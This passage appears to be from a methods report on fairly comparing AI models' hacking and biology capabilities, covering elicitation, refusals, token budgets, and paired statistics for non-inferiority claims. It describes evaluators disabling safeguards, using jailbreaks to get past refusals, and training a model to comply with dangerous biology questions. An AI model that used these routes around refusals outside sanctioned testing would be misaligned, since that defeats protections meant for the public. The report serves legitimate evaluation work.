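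These results are strong evidence that the later Mythos Preview was better at developing exploits, though not every kind. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while Mythos Preview exploited only 12. Mythos Preview also received extra instructions on ExploitGym, which may have helped it. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have closed much of the gap. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed both it and Mythos far above the earlier trend.

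### Finding flaws remains unsettled

Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because no unsaturated public benchmark existed for that skill. The closest test was a private Anthropic one that mixes two skills, since models have to find flaws and then exploit them. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time on that test, and Opus 4.8 61.5%.

Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise seemed to show that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models, but higher spending may also explain it. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them. Small open-weight models could also recognize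 several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, saw a much smaller effect. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI inferred that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. If few flaws remained, even a much better model would have had little to find, so the test on curl may have lacked assay sensitivity. A better comparison would give Mythos Preview and an earlier model the same budget and the same code, with enough known flaws for a gap to show and enough safe code to reveal false positives.

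## Giving both models an equal chance

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester spends on getting its best performance through prompts, tools, budget or further training. For example, the extra instructions Mythos Preview received on ExploitGym may account for some of its lead over GPT-5.5. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that changing the elicitation changes the score without changing the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

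### How unequal effort distorts the gap

If poor elicitation costs the reference e_r points and the candidate e_c points, the tester observes

observed shortfall = true shortfall + e_c − e_r.

Suppose the reference could solve 60% of the tasks at its best and the candidate 45%. If a tester tunes everything for the candidate but runs the reference with generic settings, the reference might score 12 points below its best while the candidate reaches its own. The candidate would then appear to trail by 3 points instead of 15, and with enough tasks it would pass a 10-point margin. Tuning only the reference could instead widen the measured gap to 27 points, and adding tasks would not correct either error.

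Hints can also create a false match. A candidate that is given the faulty section of a program skips the search that the reference has to do. This is a concern with Fort's tests of small models. If both models get the same hint, the comparison is fair, but it covers only their ability to analyse a flaw that someone else has located.

### What to hold equal

Running both models under identical conditions shows what would happen if a user swapped one for the other and changed nothing else, while giving each model its best setup shows what a committed user could do with it. Claims about dangerous capabilities usually concern committed users, since an attacker can adapt to whichever model is available. But a tester can always try one more improvement, so a fair comparison of best setups has to give testers the same information and resources for each model.

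| Setting | Hold equal | Let each model have its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Information about the task | Wording and format |
| Tools | What the tools can do | The way the model calls them |
| Harness | Time spent on tuning | The harness itself |
| Token budget | Tokens or money | How the model divides them up |
| Attempts | Number or total cost | What changes between attempts |
| Further training | Computing and expert time | Data and methods |

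Prompt wording alone can determine whether two models match. CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a public collection of tests whose maintainers did not tune prompts for individual models. This kept the tests consistent, but the maintainers acknowledge that a common prompt may suit some models better than others.

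Tools help more on some tasks than on others. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that tools raised the larger model's score from 14.9% to 19.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only from 95.8% to 96.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. A tester therefore can't correct for missing tools by adding a standard number of points. The tester can give both models identical tools to compare how well they use them, or let each model call tools in its own way to measure what a user could achieve. Either way, the tester should not deny one model a search engine or a debugger that an attacker could easily connect to it.

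A harness can matter more than the choice of model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test by the code-security company Semgrep, which asked AI systems to find flaws that let users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding flaws and penalises false alarms. Two setups of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored 53% to 61%. GLM-5.2 was therefore between 11 points ahead and 22 points behind, depending on the setup it is compared with.

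In another test, by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 hacking challenges and tied with some closed-model setups. Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the model, because the harness changed too. A better design would run each model in every harness, then compare the models within each harness and again with each model in its best harness.

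Choosing the highest of several scores biases a model's result upward, because luck helps determine which harness scores highest. The tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another. When CAISI tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, it similarly uses one set of scenarios to pick the strongest attack on each model and reports that attack's success on a different set.

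Giving both models the same token budget can still hide a gap between them if the budget is too small. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers limit them to control costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models released in November 2025 made better use of large budgets than older ones did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

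Suppose two models each solve 10% of tasks with 2 million tokens, but one gains 5 percentage points with every doubling of the budget and the other gains 2. At 64 million tokens, they would solve 35% and 20%. A test at 2 million tokens alone would not show this gap, so a tester should report success rates across a range of budgets.

AISI ran this kind of check when it compared open and closed models. Its main test allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks, each open model still corresponded to the same closed models.

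The tester also has to decide how to count tokens. CAISI counts every output token in full but gives input tokens much less weight, so its limit of 1 million weighted tokens is not directly comparable to AISI's limits. Setting a model to reason for longer uses more tokens and can raise its score. On the 2024 AIME without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% at its lowest setting and 95.8% at its highest.

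Both models should get the same number of attempts when comparing their reliability, and the same amount of money when comparing what an attacker can afford. Both also have to be scored by the same rule. AsiaOne's figure of 3 out of 13 attack scenarios for GLM-5.3 counts every scenario the model completed at least once. More attempts can raise this count but never lower it, so it is not comparable to another model's average success rate.

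Testing both models as released shows what people can do with them on the first day, and testing them after further training shows what more they could be made to do. Tse and colleagues want developers to do both before an open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. The amount of training should depend on the attacker the tester has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of matching elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, but notes that the policy doesn't specify those resources. If the tester trains only the candidate, the result shows what an attacker could make it do, but not whether the reference would improve as much with the same training.

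### Separating refusals from inability

A model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could have done the task. The gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological risks because it always refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and those that run closed models can add system-level safeguards, such as filters that block requests or answers. CAISI switched off these system-level safeguards when it measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it left every model's trained refusals in place. AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

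The way refusals are handled can change which model scores higher. Suppose each model faces 100 tasks. The public version of the reference model refuses 40 and solves 45 of the rest. With safeguards off, it also solves 18 of the 40 it had refused, for a total of 63. The candidate model never refuses and solves 50.

| How the tester counts refusals | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 45% | 50% |
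| By leaving those tasks out of the reference's score | 75% | 50% |
| By running every task with safeguards off | 63% | 50% |

The first row compares the models' public versions, and the last compares their ability. The middle row measures neither, because the reference model refused mostly harder tasks, so its score there is based on an easier test.

Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients don't take their assigned drug. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps these patients in their original groups and estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. Grouping patients by the treatment they actually took comes closer to measuring the effect of the drug itself. But patients who follow instructions may be healthier to begin with, which biases the comparison in the same way as leaving out refused tasks. Investigators often report both analyses in non-inferiority trials, because patients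 who skip their treatment can make two drugs look alike.

Unlike investigators, AI testers can run the refused tasks again with safeguards off. If the developer won't allow that, they can try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, but jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. CAISI found that the most effective jailbreak for openly malicious hacking questions tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals with a few repeat attempts.

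Results from public versions still matter, because they show what an attacker can get. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. An attacker without special access might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a more capable model that refuses. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and covers only the techniques it tried.

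An open-weight model's refusals are less informative because attackers can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or motivation to remove them, but highly motivated attackers may do so. Refusal rates also depend on how the tester phrases the request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but none of 10 exploit-development tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit.

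### Comparison at equal cost

A cheap model can make up for low reliability with more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5 would buy about 45 with V4-Pro. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

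1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10), as in the earlier Kimi K3 example, and 99% in 45 attempts.

However, repeated attempts often fail together because a model that misinterprets a task once is likely to do so again. Wallace and colleagues account for this by replacing k with k^α, where α is below 1 if failures tend to coincide. The table shows three invented models that all average 10% on their first attempt.

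| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 45 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Attempts tend to fail together (α = 0.5) | 10% | 28% | 51% |
| Always solves one task in ten, never the others | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An average success rate can't distinguish these models, so the tester has to give each model several attempts at every task and record how the results vary within tasks. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of professional-level hacking challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker privately searching public code, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live network.

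Retries don't help if the true success rate is zero. Kimi K3 failed to achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, which could mean that it lacks the ability altogether. But a model with a 1% chance per attempt on each flaw would also score zero about two times in three, and 45 independent attempts would give it a 36% chance of succeeding at least once on a given flaw. More attempts at the same flaws would help distinguish these possibilities.

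In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often completed the early stages. Extra attempts would help only if it sometimes completed the later stages too.

An attacker also has to recognise a success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text confirms success, but somebody has to check whether a report of a new software flaw is correct. AISI describes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If Opus 4.5 succeeds 60% of the time and V4-Pro 10%, each success costs about $21 with Opus 4.5 and $2.80 with V4-Pro at the prices above. If an expert also charges $100 to check each attempt, the figures rise to about $188 and $1,003, which makes V4-Pro the more expensive model per success.

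The estimate of 45 attempts may also be too high for difficult work, because AISI's prices come from tasks that were easy for both models. On a hard task, a failing model may keep going until it reaches its token limit. On The Last Ones, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. But V4-Pro did worse on it than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the frontier, so the extra runs might not achieve much.

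Other pairs of models differ much less in price. AISI's figures were $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, so the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6 buys only two or three with GLM-5.2. In its April 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4-Pro was 53% cheaper on one benchmark and 41% more expensive on another.

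A comparison at equal cost should set the same total budget for each model, including the cost of checking, and use each model in the most effective way within that budget. This comparison shows what an attacker can buy, so testers should report it alongside the comparison at equal numbers of attempts.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss deliberately gave that model an advantage over the open-weight models it was compared with, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, assuming a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and gave it a web browser. The other models received no such training and did not have the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this underestimated their worst-case capabilities.

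In biology tests by the outside nonprofit SecureBio, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The training may explain this lead, so the results can't show that gpt-oss was the better model to begin with. But OpenAI was trying to show that gpt-oss was not much better than existing open models, and the extra training made that harder, because the lead would probably have been smaller with equal training. Wallace and colleagues also tested the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, and another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

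A tester who can't treat two models equally should favour whichever model makes the claim harder to prove. That means favouring the frontier model when the claim is that a cheap model matches it, and the new model when the claim is that it adds no risk or is safely behind.

This reasoning only works if OpenAI got close to the best that gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues mention small training sets and simple harnesses among the reasons they may have fallen short. The hacking results are less informative than the biology results. Without hints, every model scored zero on the simulated networks, so that version of the test could not have shown a gap. The study also doesn't set a margin for what would count as a "substantial" advance.

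METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the training method before release. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days that would improve elicitation or add tests. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted 9 as adopted. METR considered six urgent, including one to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, which was to set clear criteria for when a model is highly capable.

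None of METR's six urgent recommendations was for OpenAI to train the comparison models. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and under a nondisclosure agreement it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Its review is evidence that OpenAI made a serious effort to bring out gpt-oss's abilities, but it doesn't show that the other open models got an equal chance.

Later government evaluations have compared models more evenly. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used the same harness and budget for every model on each agentic benchmark, and ran GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's recommended settings. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly, and it reported safeguards separately from capability. AISI did not tune its setup for open models, and says its estimate that they lag by 4 to 7 months probably understates their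 abilities slightly.

Neither institute gave GLM-5.2 the kind of training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, so their results don't show how dangerous an attacker could make it. To compare it with a frontier model after such training, testers would have to train both with the same resources, which requires the developer's cooperation if the frontier model is closed.

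## Calculating the result and the number of tasks needed

After a fair test, every task has one of four outcomes: both models solved it, only the reference did, only the candidate did, or neither did. A tester who records how many tasks had each outcome can usually measure the gap between the models much more precisely than one who records only the two overall scores, because how often the models disagreed can't be calculated from those two scores.

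### A paired comparison by hand

The table shows invented results for 200 hacking tasks, with one attempt by each model at each task.

| | Candidate solved | Candidate failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solved | 96 | 26 | 122 |
| Reference failed | 14 | 64 | 78 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The reference solved 61% of the tasks and the candidate 55%, a shortfall of 6 points. The whole shortfall comes from the 40 tasks that exactly one model solved, since (26 − 14) / 200 = 0.06. Those 40 tasks also give the discordance, D, which is 40 / 200, or 20%. The standard error of the shortfall is

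SE = √( (D − d̂²) / n ),

where d̂ is the observed shortfall and n the number of tasks. Here it is √( (0.20 − 0.0036) / 200 ) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, use the same formula for a stroke study in which neurologists assess every patient twice on the same day, once in person and once remotely.

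A tester with only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. The tester would then need about two and a half times as many tasks to match the precision of the paired analysis. The saving is similar on real data. In 40 comparisons between open-weight models, Kotawala (2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*) found that a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

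McNemar's test gives the probability that the 40 discordant tasks would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 if the models were equally good. The test statistic is (26 − 14)² / (26 + 14) = 3.6, which gives p = 0.058. The 90% confidence interval for the shortfall, 6 ± 1.645 × 3.1, runs from 0.8 to 11.2 points. Because the interval extends past the 10-point margin, the results show neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. Many reports would still call this "no significant difference", and some would go on to call it a match.

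This 90% interval excludes zero, even though the difference was not significant in McNemar's test. The results are consistent because the test uses a 5% threshold, which corresponds to a 95% interval, and that interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 12.1 points).

The p-value also depends on which version of McNemar's test the tester chooses. The exact version, which adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as this one, gives 0.081. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.060. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too conservative. A conservative test protects readers from false discoveries in most research, but here it would help somebody who wants to report that two models don't differ, which is another reason to judge a match by the interval and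 the margin.

A paired analysis can also reduce the uncertainty about GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. Their scores on CAISI's 285 challenges correspond to 112 and 138 solved tasks, but these totals don't show how many tasks only one of the models solved. The results would favour a match most if GLM-5.2 solved nothing that Opus 4.8 missed, so that their results differed on only 26 tasks. Even then, the 95% interval for the shortfall would run from about 6 to 12 percentage points, so no pattern of results on the individual tasks could have established a match within 10 points.

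Sometimes a tester has a result for a task from only one of the models, perhaps because the other's run crashed. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a way to keep these incomplete pairs, but it assumes that whether a result is missing is unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. If a model runs out of time on hard tasks, the tester should count those tasks as failures, because dropping them would overstate the model's success rate.

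### How many tasks to plan for

Before the test, a tester can work out how many tasks would give a good chance of recognising a real match. Suppose the models are equally capable. The candidate passes a non-inferiority test if d̂ + 1.645 × SE is below the margin, M. The observed shortfall will be below 0.84 × SE in 80% of tests, so the test has 80% power if M is at least (1.645 + 0.84) × SE. With no true difference, SE is √(D / n), and therefore

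n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D / M² ≈ 6.18 × D / M².

An equivalence test needs more tasks because the candidate can fail it by scoring too low or too high. To keep the total chance of failure at 20%, the tester must allow 10% on each side, which raises 0.84 to 1.28 and 6.18 to 8.56.

| Discordance | Non-inferior within 10 points | Non-inferior within 5 points | Equivalent within 10 points | Equivalent within 5 points |
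|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 248 | 86 | 343 |
| 20% | 124 | 495 | 172 | 686 |
| 30% | 186 | 742 | 257 | 1,028 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed, and halving the discordance halves it. The figures of 124 and 495 tasks are based on a false-match rate of up to 5%. A 2.5% rate is more appropriate for a claim that restrictions are pointless, and using it changes 1.645 to 1.96 and raises the figures to 157 and 628 tasks. If a claim requires a match at several essential stages, each stage needs at least this many tasks.

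The tester has to estimate the discordance in advance, preferably from a pilot with the same two models. If both models solve 60% of tasks and their results are unrelated, discordance is 48%, and showing non-inferiority within 10 points takes 297 tasks. Discordance is usually lower because models tend to fail the same tasks.

But low discordance can also mean that a test is uninformative. On ExploitGym, the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed on only 11% of tasks, largely because both models failed most of them. Their results differed on about half of the tasks that at least one of them solved.

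Sample-size calculators can also lead testers to use too few tasks. In Kotawala's example, detecting a gap between success rates of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 paired tasks, but a user who adjusts the output of some popular calculators for pairing in the obvious way gets 515. Those calculators give a number for each of two separate groups, and the adjustment doesn't account for both models' results adding random variation to the gap. The same mistake would halve the number of tasks in a test for a match.

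### If the candidate is slightly worse

All of these figures assume that the models are equally capable. Schumi and Wittes note that drug trials usually make this assumption too, and that the number of patients falls considerably if the new drug is a little better. For a cheap model, a small shortfall is often more realistic. If d is the true shortfall, the formula for non-inferiority becomes

n = 6.18 × (D − d²) / (M − d)².

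With 20% discordance and a 10-point margin, the number of tasks changes as follows.

| True shortfall | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|
| −3 points (the candidate is better) | 73 |
| 0 points | 124 |
| 3 points | 252 |
| 6 points | 759 |

In the invented example, a candidate that was really 6 points worse would still be a match by the tester's definition. But a test with 200 tasks would have only about a 36% chance of showing it. The tester could add tasks, but should choose the number before looking at the results, because stopping as soon as the candidate passes would raise the rate of false matches.

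### What an existing benchmark can support

Often the number of tasks is already fixed, and the useful calculation runs the other way:

M = 2.49 × √( D / n ).

The table gives the smallest margin at which a non-inferiority test has 80% power, assuming 20% discordance, no true difference and one attempt per task.

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks | 8 | 39 points |
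| ExploitBench | 41 | 17 points |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 70 | 13 points |
| CAISI's challenges | 285 | 7 points |

The figure for eight tasks is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable for so few tasks. Small benchmarks can still reveal large differences. ExploitBench's 41 flaws were enough to show that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models, but they could not show that two models match within 5 points unless both had the same result on almost every flaw.

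*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether models with heavily compressed parameters wrote code as well as more precise versions. Its 3-point margin was close to the smallest that its 542-task benchmark could support. By the formula above, 542 tasks give 80% power at that margin only if discordance is below about 8%. After a correction for testing several model sizes, the p-value for non-inferiority was below 0.001 at one size and 0.051 at two others. The results at those two sizes narrowly missed the 5% threshold, so they don't establish a match, but they aren't evidence of a large loss either.

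After the test, the tester can also report the tightest margin the results support, which in the invented example is 11.2 points at a 5% error rate or 12.1 points at 2.5%. A tester who planned for a 10-point margin should still report that the test failed, along with this margin. Very tight bounds tend to require a lot of data. Ferrara, for example, needed 11,216 paired trials for the bound of 0.15 points.

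### Checking a published planning table

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides tables for planning such tests. Developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and they often claim that it performs as well as the original. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original answered the same questions, and used the discordance in each comparison to calculate how many questions a test would need to show equivalence within 2 points. The last column of the table below corrects an error in that calculation.

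| Benchmark | Median discordance | Questions according to Singh | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

Singh's formula uses 1.645 and 0.84, like the formula for non-inferiority above, but the tables give 80% as the power of two one-sided tests when there is no true difference. With the number of questions from this formula, an equally capable model would fail the test that it isn't too weak 20% of the time and the test that it isn't too strong another 20% of the time, so the power is about 60%.

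The appendix explains why 1.645 is correct for the error rate but doesn't justify using 0.84 for the power. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 when the true difference is zero. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, does the same, and uses 0.84 only when the true difference is not zero. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review of clinical trial design, uses 0.84 for equivalence, as Singh does.

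The correction raises every figure by about 39%, including the figures in Singh's tables for 1-point and 3-point margins and the threshold in the paper's audit of published claims. Singh's leading example compares two compressed versions of the same model, which disagreed on 17.7% of mathematics questions. Showing that they are equivalent within 2 points would take about 3,780 questions, compared with 2,730 in the paper and the 1,000 that Singh ran. With the correction, showing equivalence takes slightly more questions than detecting a difference as large as the margin, as Lakens notes, whereas Singh states that it takes fewer.

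Singh's original figures are still correct for non-inferiority, because a one-sided test has 80% power with that many questions. Singh also notes that they are minimums, since any true difference raises the number of questions needed. In the leading example, the observed gap was 0.58 points. If that were the true gap, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 5,400 questions.

The correction does not change the tables' main finding that the number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, which has little to do with how hard the benchmark is. For example, GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions.

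Testers shouldn't use these discordance rates to compare a cheap open-weight model with a frontier model, though, because a compressed model is nearly a copy of its original, and the two disagree less often than models from different companies probably would. Kotawala found correlations ranging from 0.45 to 0.99 even among models next to each other on a leaderboard. If both models answered half the questions correctly, these would correspond to discordance rates of about 28% and 0.5%.

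Equal scores don't remove the uncertainty. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two disagreed on some questions. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 correct answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into correct ones. The observed gap is zero, but the 90% interval extends about 7 points in either direction, which is too wide to show that the models are within 5 points of each other.

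### Very small counts

The usual formula for the standard error breaks down when a model succeeds on none of the tasks or all of them, because it gives a standard error of zero. An exact bound uses the binomial distribution instead. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this chance equal to the allowed error rate, α, and solves for the highest plausible rate:

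upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. With α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/41), or about 7%. The earlier figure of 9% is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% error on each side. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug side effects, describes a shortcut called the "rule of three", which estimates the bound as 3 / n. For 41 tasks this also gives about 7%, but it is useless for three tasks, where it gives 100% and the exact bound is 63%.

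The same reasoning gives a lower bound of α^(1/n) on the true success rate of a model that passes all n tests. A model that passed three out of three, the number of tests in Fort's summary table, could have a true success rate as low as 37%. If the reference model also passed all three, its true rate could be as low as 37% too, so we could infer almost nothing from the tie about the gap between the two rates.

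Comparing two models on a few tasks causes a similar problem. If both models get the same result on each of AISI's eight expert-level tasks, the discordance is zero. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, and the models appear to match within any margin, however small.

Score-based intervals avoid this. For each possible value of the true shortfall, the tester works out what the standard error would be if that value were correct, and keeps the values that are compatible with the results. The statistician Toshiro Tango developed a widely used version for paired data, and *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the full formula. When the models never disagree, it simplifies to

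± z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. Eight tasks without a single disagreement therefore leave an interval of ±25 points. With the 200 invented tasks, Tango's interval runs from 0.8 to 11.3 points, almost the same as the simple one. Hengelbrock and colleagues note that a matching hypothesis test is standard for paired non-inferiority studies, and that it becomes McNemar's test when the margin is zero.

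### Repeated attempts

Testers often run each model several times on every task, but n is still the number of tasks. AISI's 70 short tasks with five attempts each therefore give an n of 70, not 350. The tester should average each model's attempts at each task, subtract one model's average from the other's to get a gap for every task, and divide the standard deviation of these gaps by √n to get the standard error of the average gap.

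Whether extra attempts help depends on the kind of accuracy being measured. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on all similar tasks. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, published the paper as NIST AI 800-3.

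The table shows how the distinction affects a comparison of two models on 70 tasks. It uses two invented figures: discordance is 20% with one attempt each, and three-quarters of the variance in the gap comes from luck within tasks, with the rest coming from real differences between tasks.

| Attempts per task | Standard error for these 70 tasks | Standard error for all similar tasks | Smallest margin for all similar tasks |
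|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 5.3 points | 13 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points | 7 points |

The standard error for all similar tasks never falls below 2.7 points, however many attempts the models get. Counting 350 attempts as 350 separate tasks would make the test appear to support a 6-point margin, when it supports one of about 8 points. A claim about dangerous capability concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers choose targets that are not in the benchmark.

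Two benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much extra attempts help. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. On questions about tables of data, models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent between attempts, but their scores varied less from question to question. Extra attempts would therefore help most with the fallacy set, while the table set needs more questions.

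Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model. In their tests on 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. It relies on more assumptions about the data, so a tester using it to establish a match should check that the simple averages also suggest a match.

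*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows how repeated runs can make a match look more certain than it is. It tested for equivalence within 5 points by comparing the average scores of three runs on thousands of questions. The runs differed only because the servers did not always return the same answer, so the test ignored the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The paper acknowledges this and says comparing results question by question would have been better. This comparison would have needed no further runs, but the researchers had not kept the records that linked each question across conditions.

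### Related tasks

The formulas also assume that tasks are independent of one another. In practice, ten tasks might use the same program, and a model that understands the program may do well on all ten. Statisticians call such groups clusters. To account for them, a tester multiplies the required number of tasks by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of tasks in a cluster and ρ measures how alike the gaps between the two models are within a cluster. If the 200 invented tasks came from 20 programs with ten tasks each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 200 tasks would be worth about 105 independent ones, and the 90% interval for the shortfall would widen to between −1 and 13 points. Planning for a 10-point margin would take about 235 tasks instead of 124.

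The effect can be far larger when clusters are big. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. One pair of models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and after allowing for this, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 questions would be needed, more than the benchmark contains. Grouping by subject made much less difference for most of the other neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

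The answer also depends on how the tester defines the clusters. Kotawala found that between five and nine of the nine neighbouring pairs had too few questions, depending on whether the clusters were subjects, halves of subjects or levels of difficulty. For hacking tasks, it is sensible to cluster by the program or network that the tasks share. The tester should choose the clusters before seeing the results. No formula can estimate the variation between clusters when there is only one. ExploitBench's 41 flaws, for example, are all in one browser engine, so a tester can't use them to measure how much the gap between two models varies between engines.

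A tester can use a bootstrap instead of the formulas. A computer draws many new samples of tasks at random from the original results, with repeats allowed, and keeps both models' results for each task together. The candidate passes if the shortfall is below the margin in at least 95% of the samples. When tasks are related, the computer should draw whole clusters rather than individual tasks.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a bootstrap to test whether an AI model can replace one member of a panel of human annotators without making the panel much less consistent. It reports that about 100 items were often enough. That number doesn't carry over to parity claims, because the test replaces only one annotation per item and its margin widens when the human annotators disagree more.

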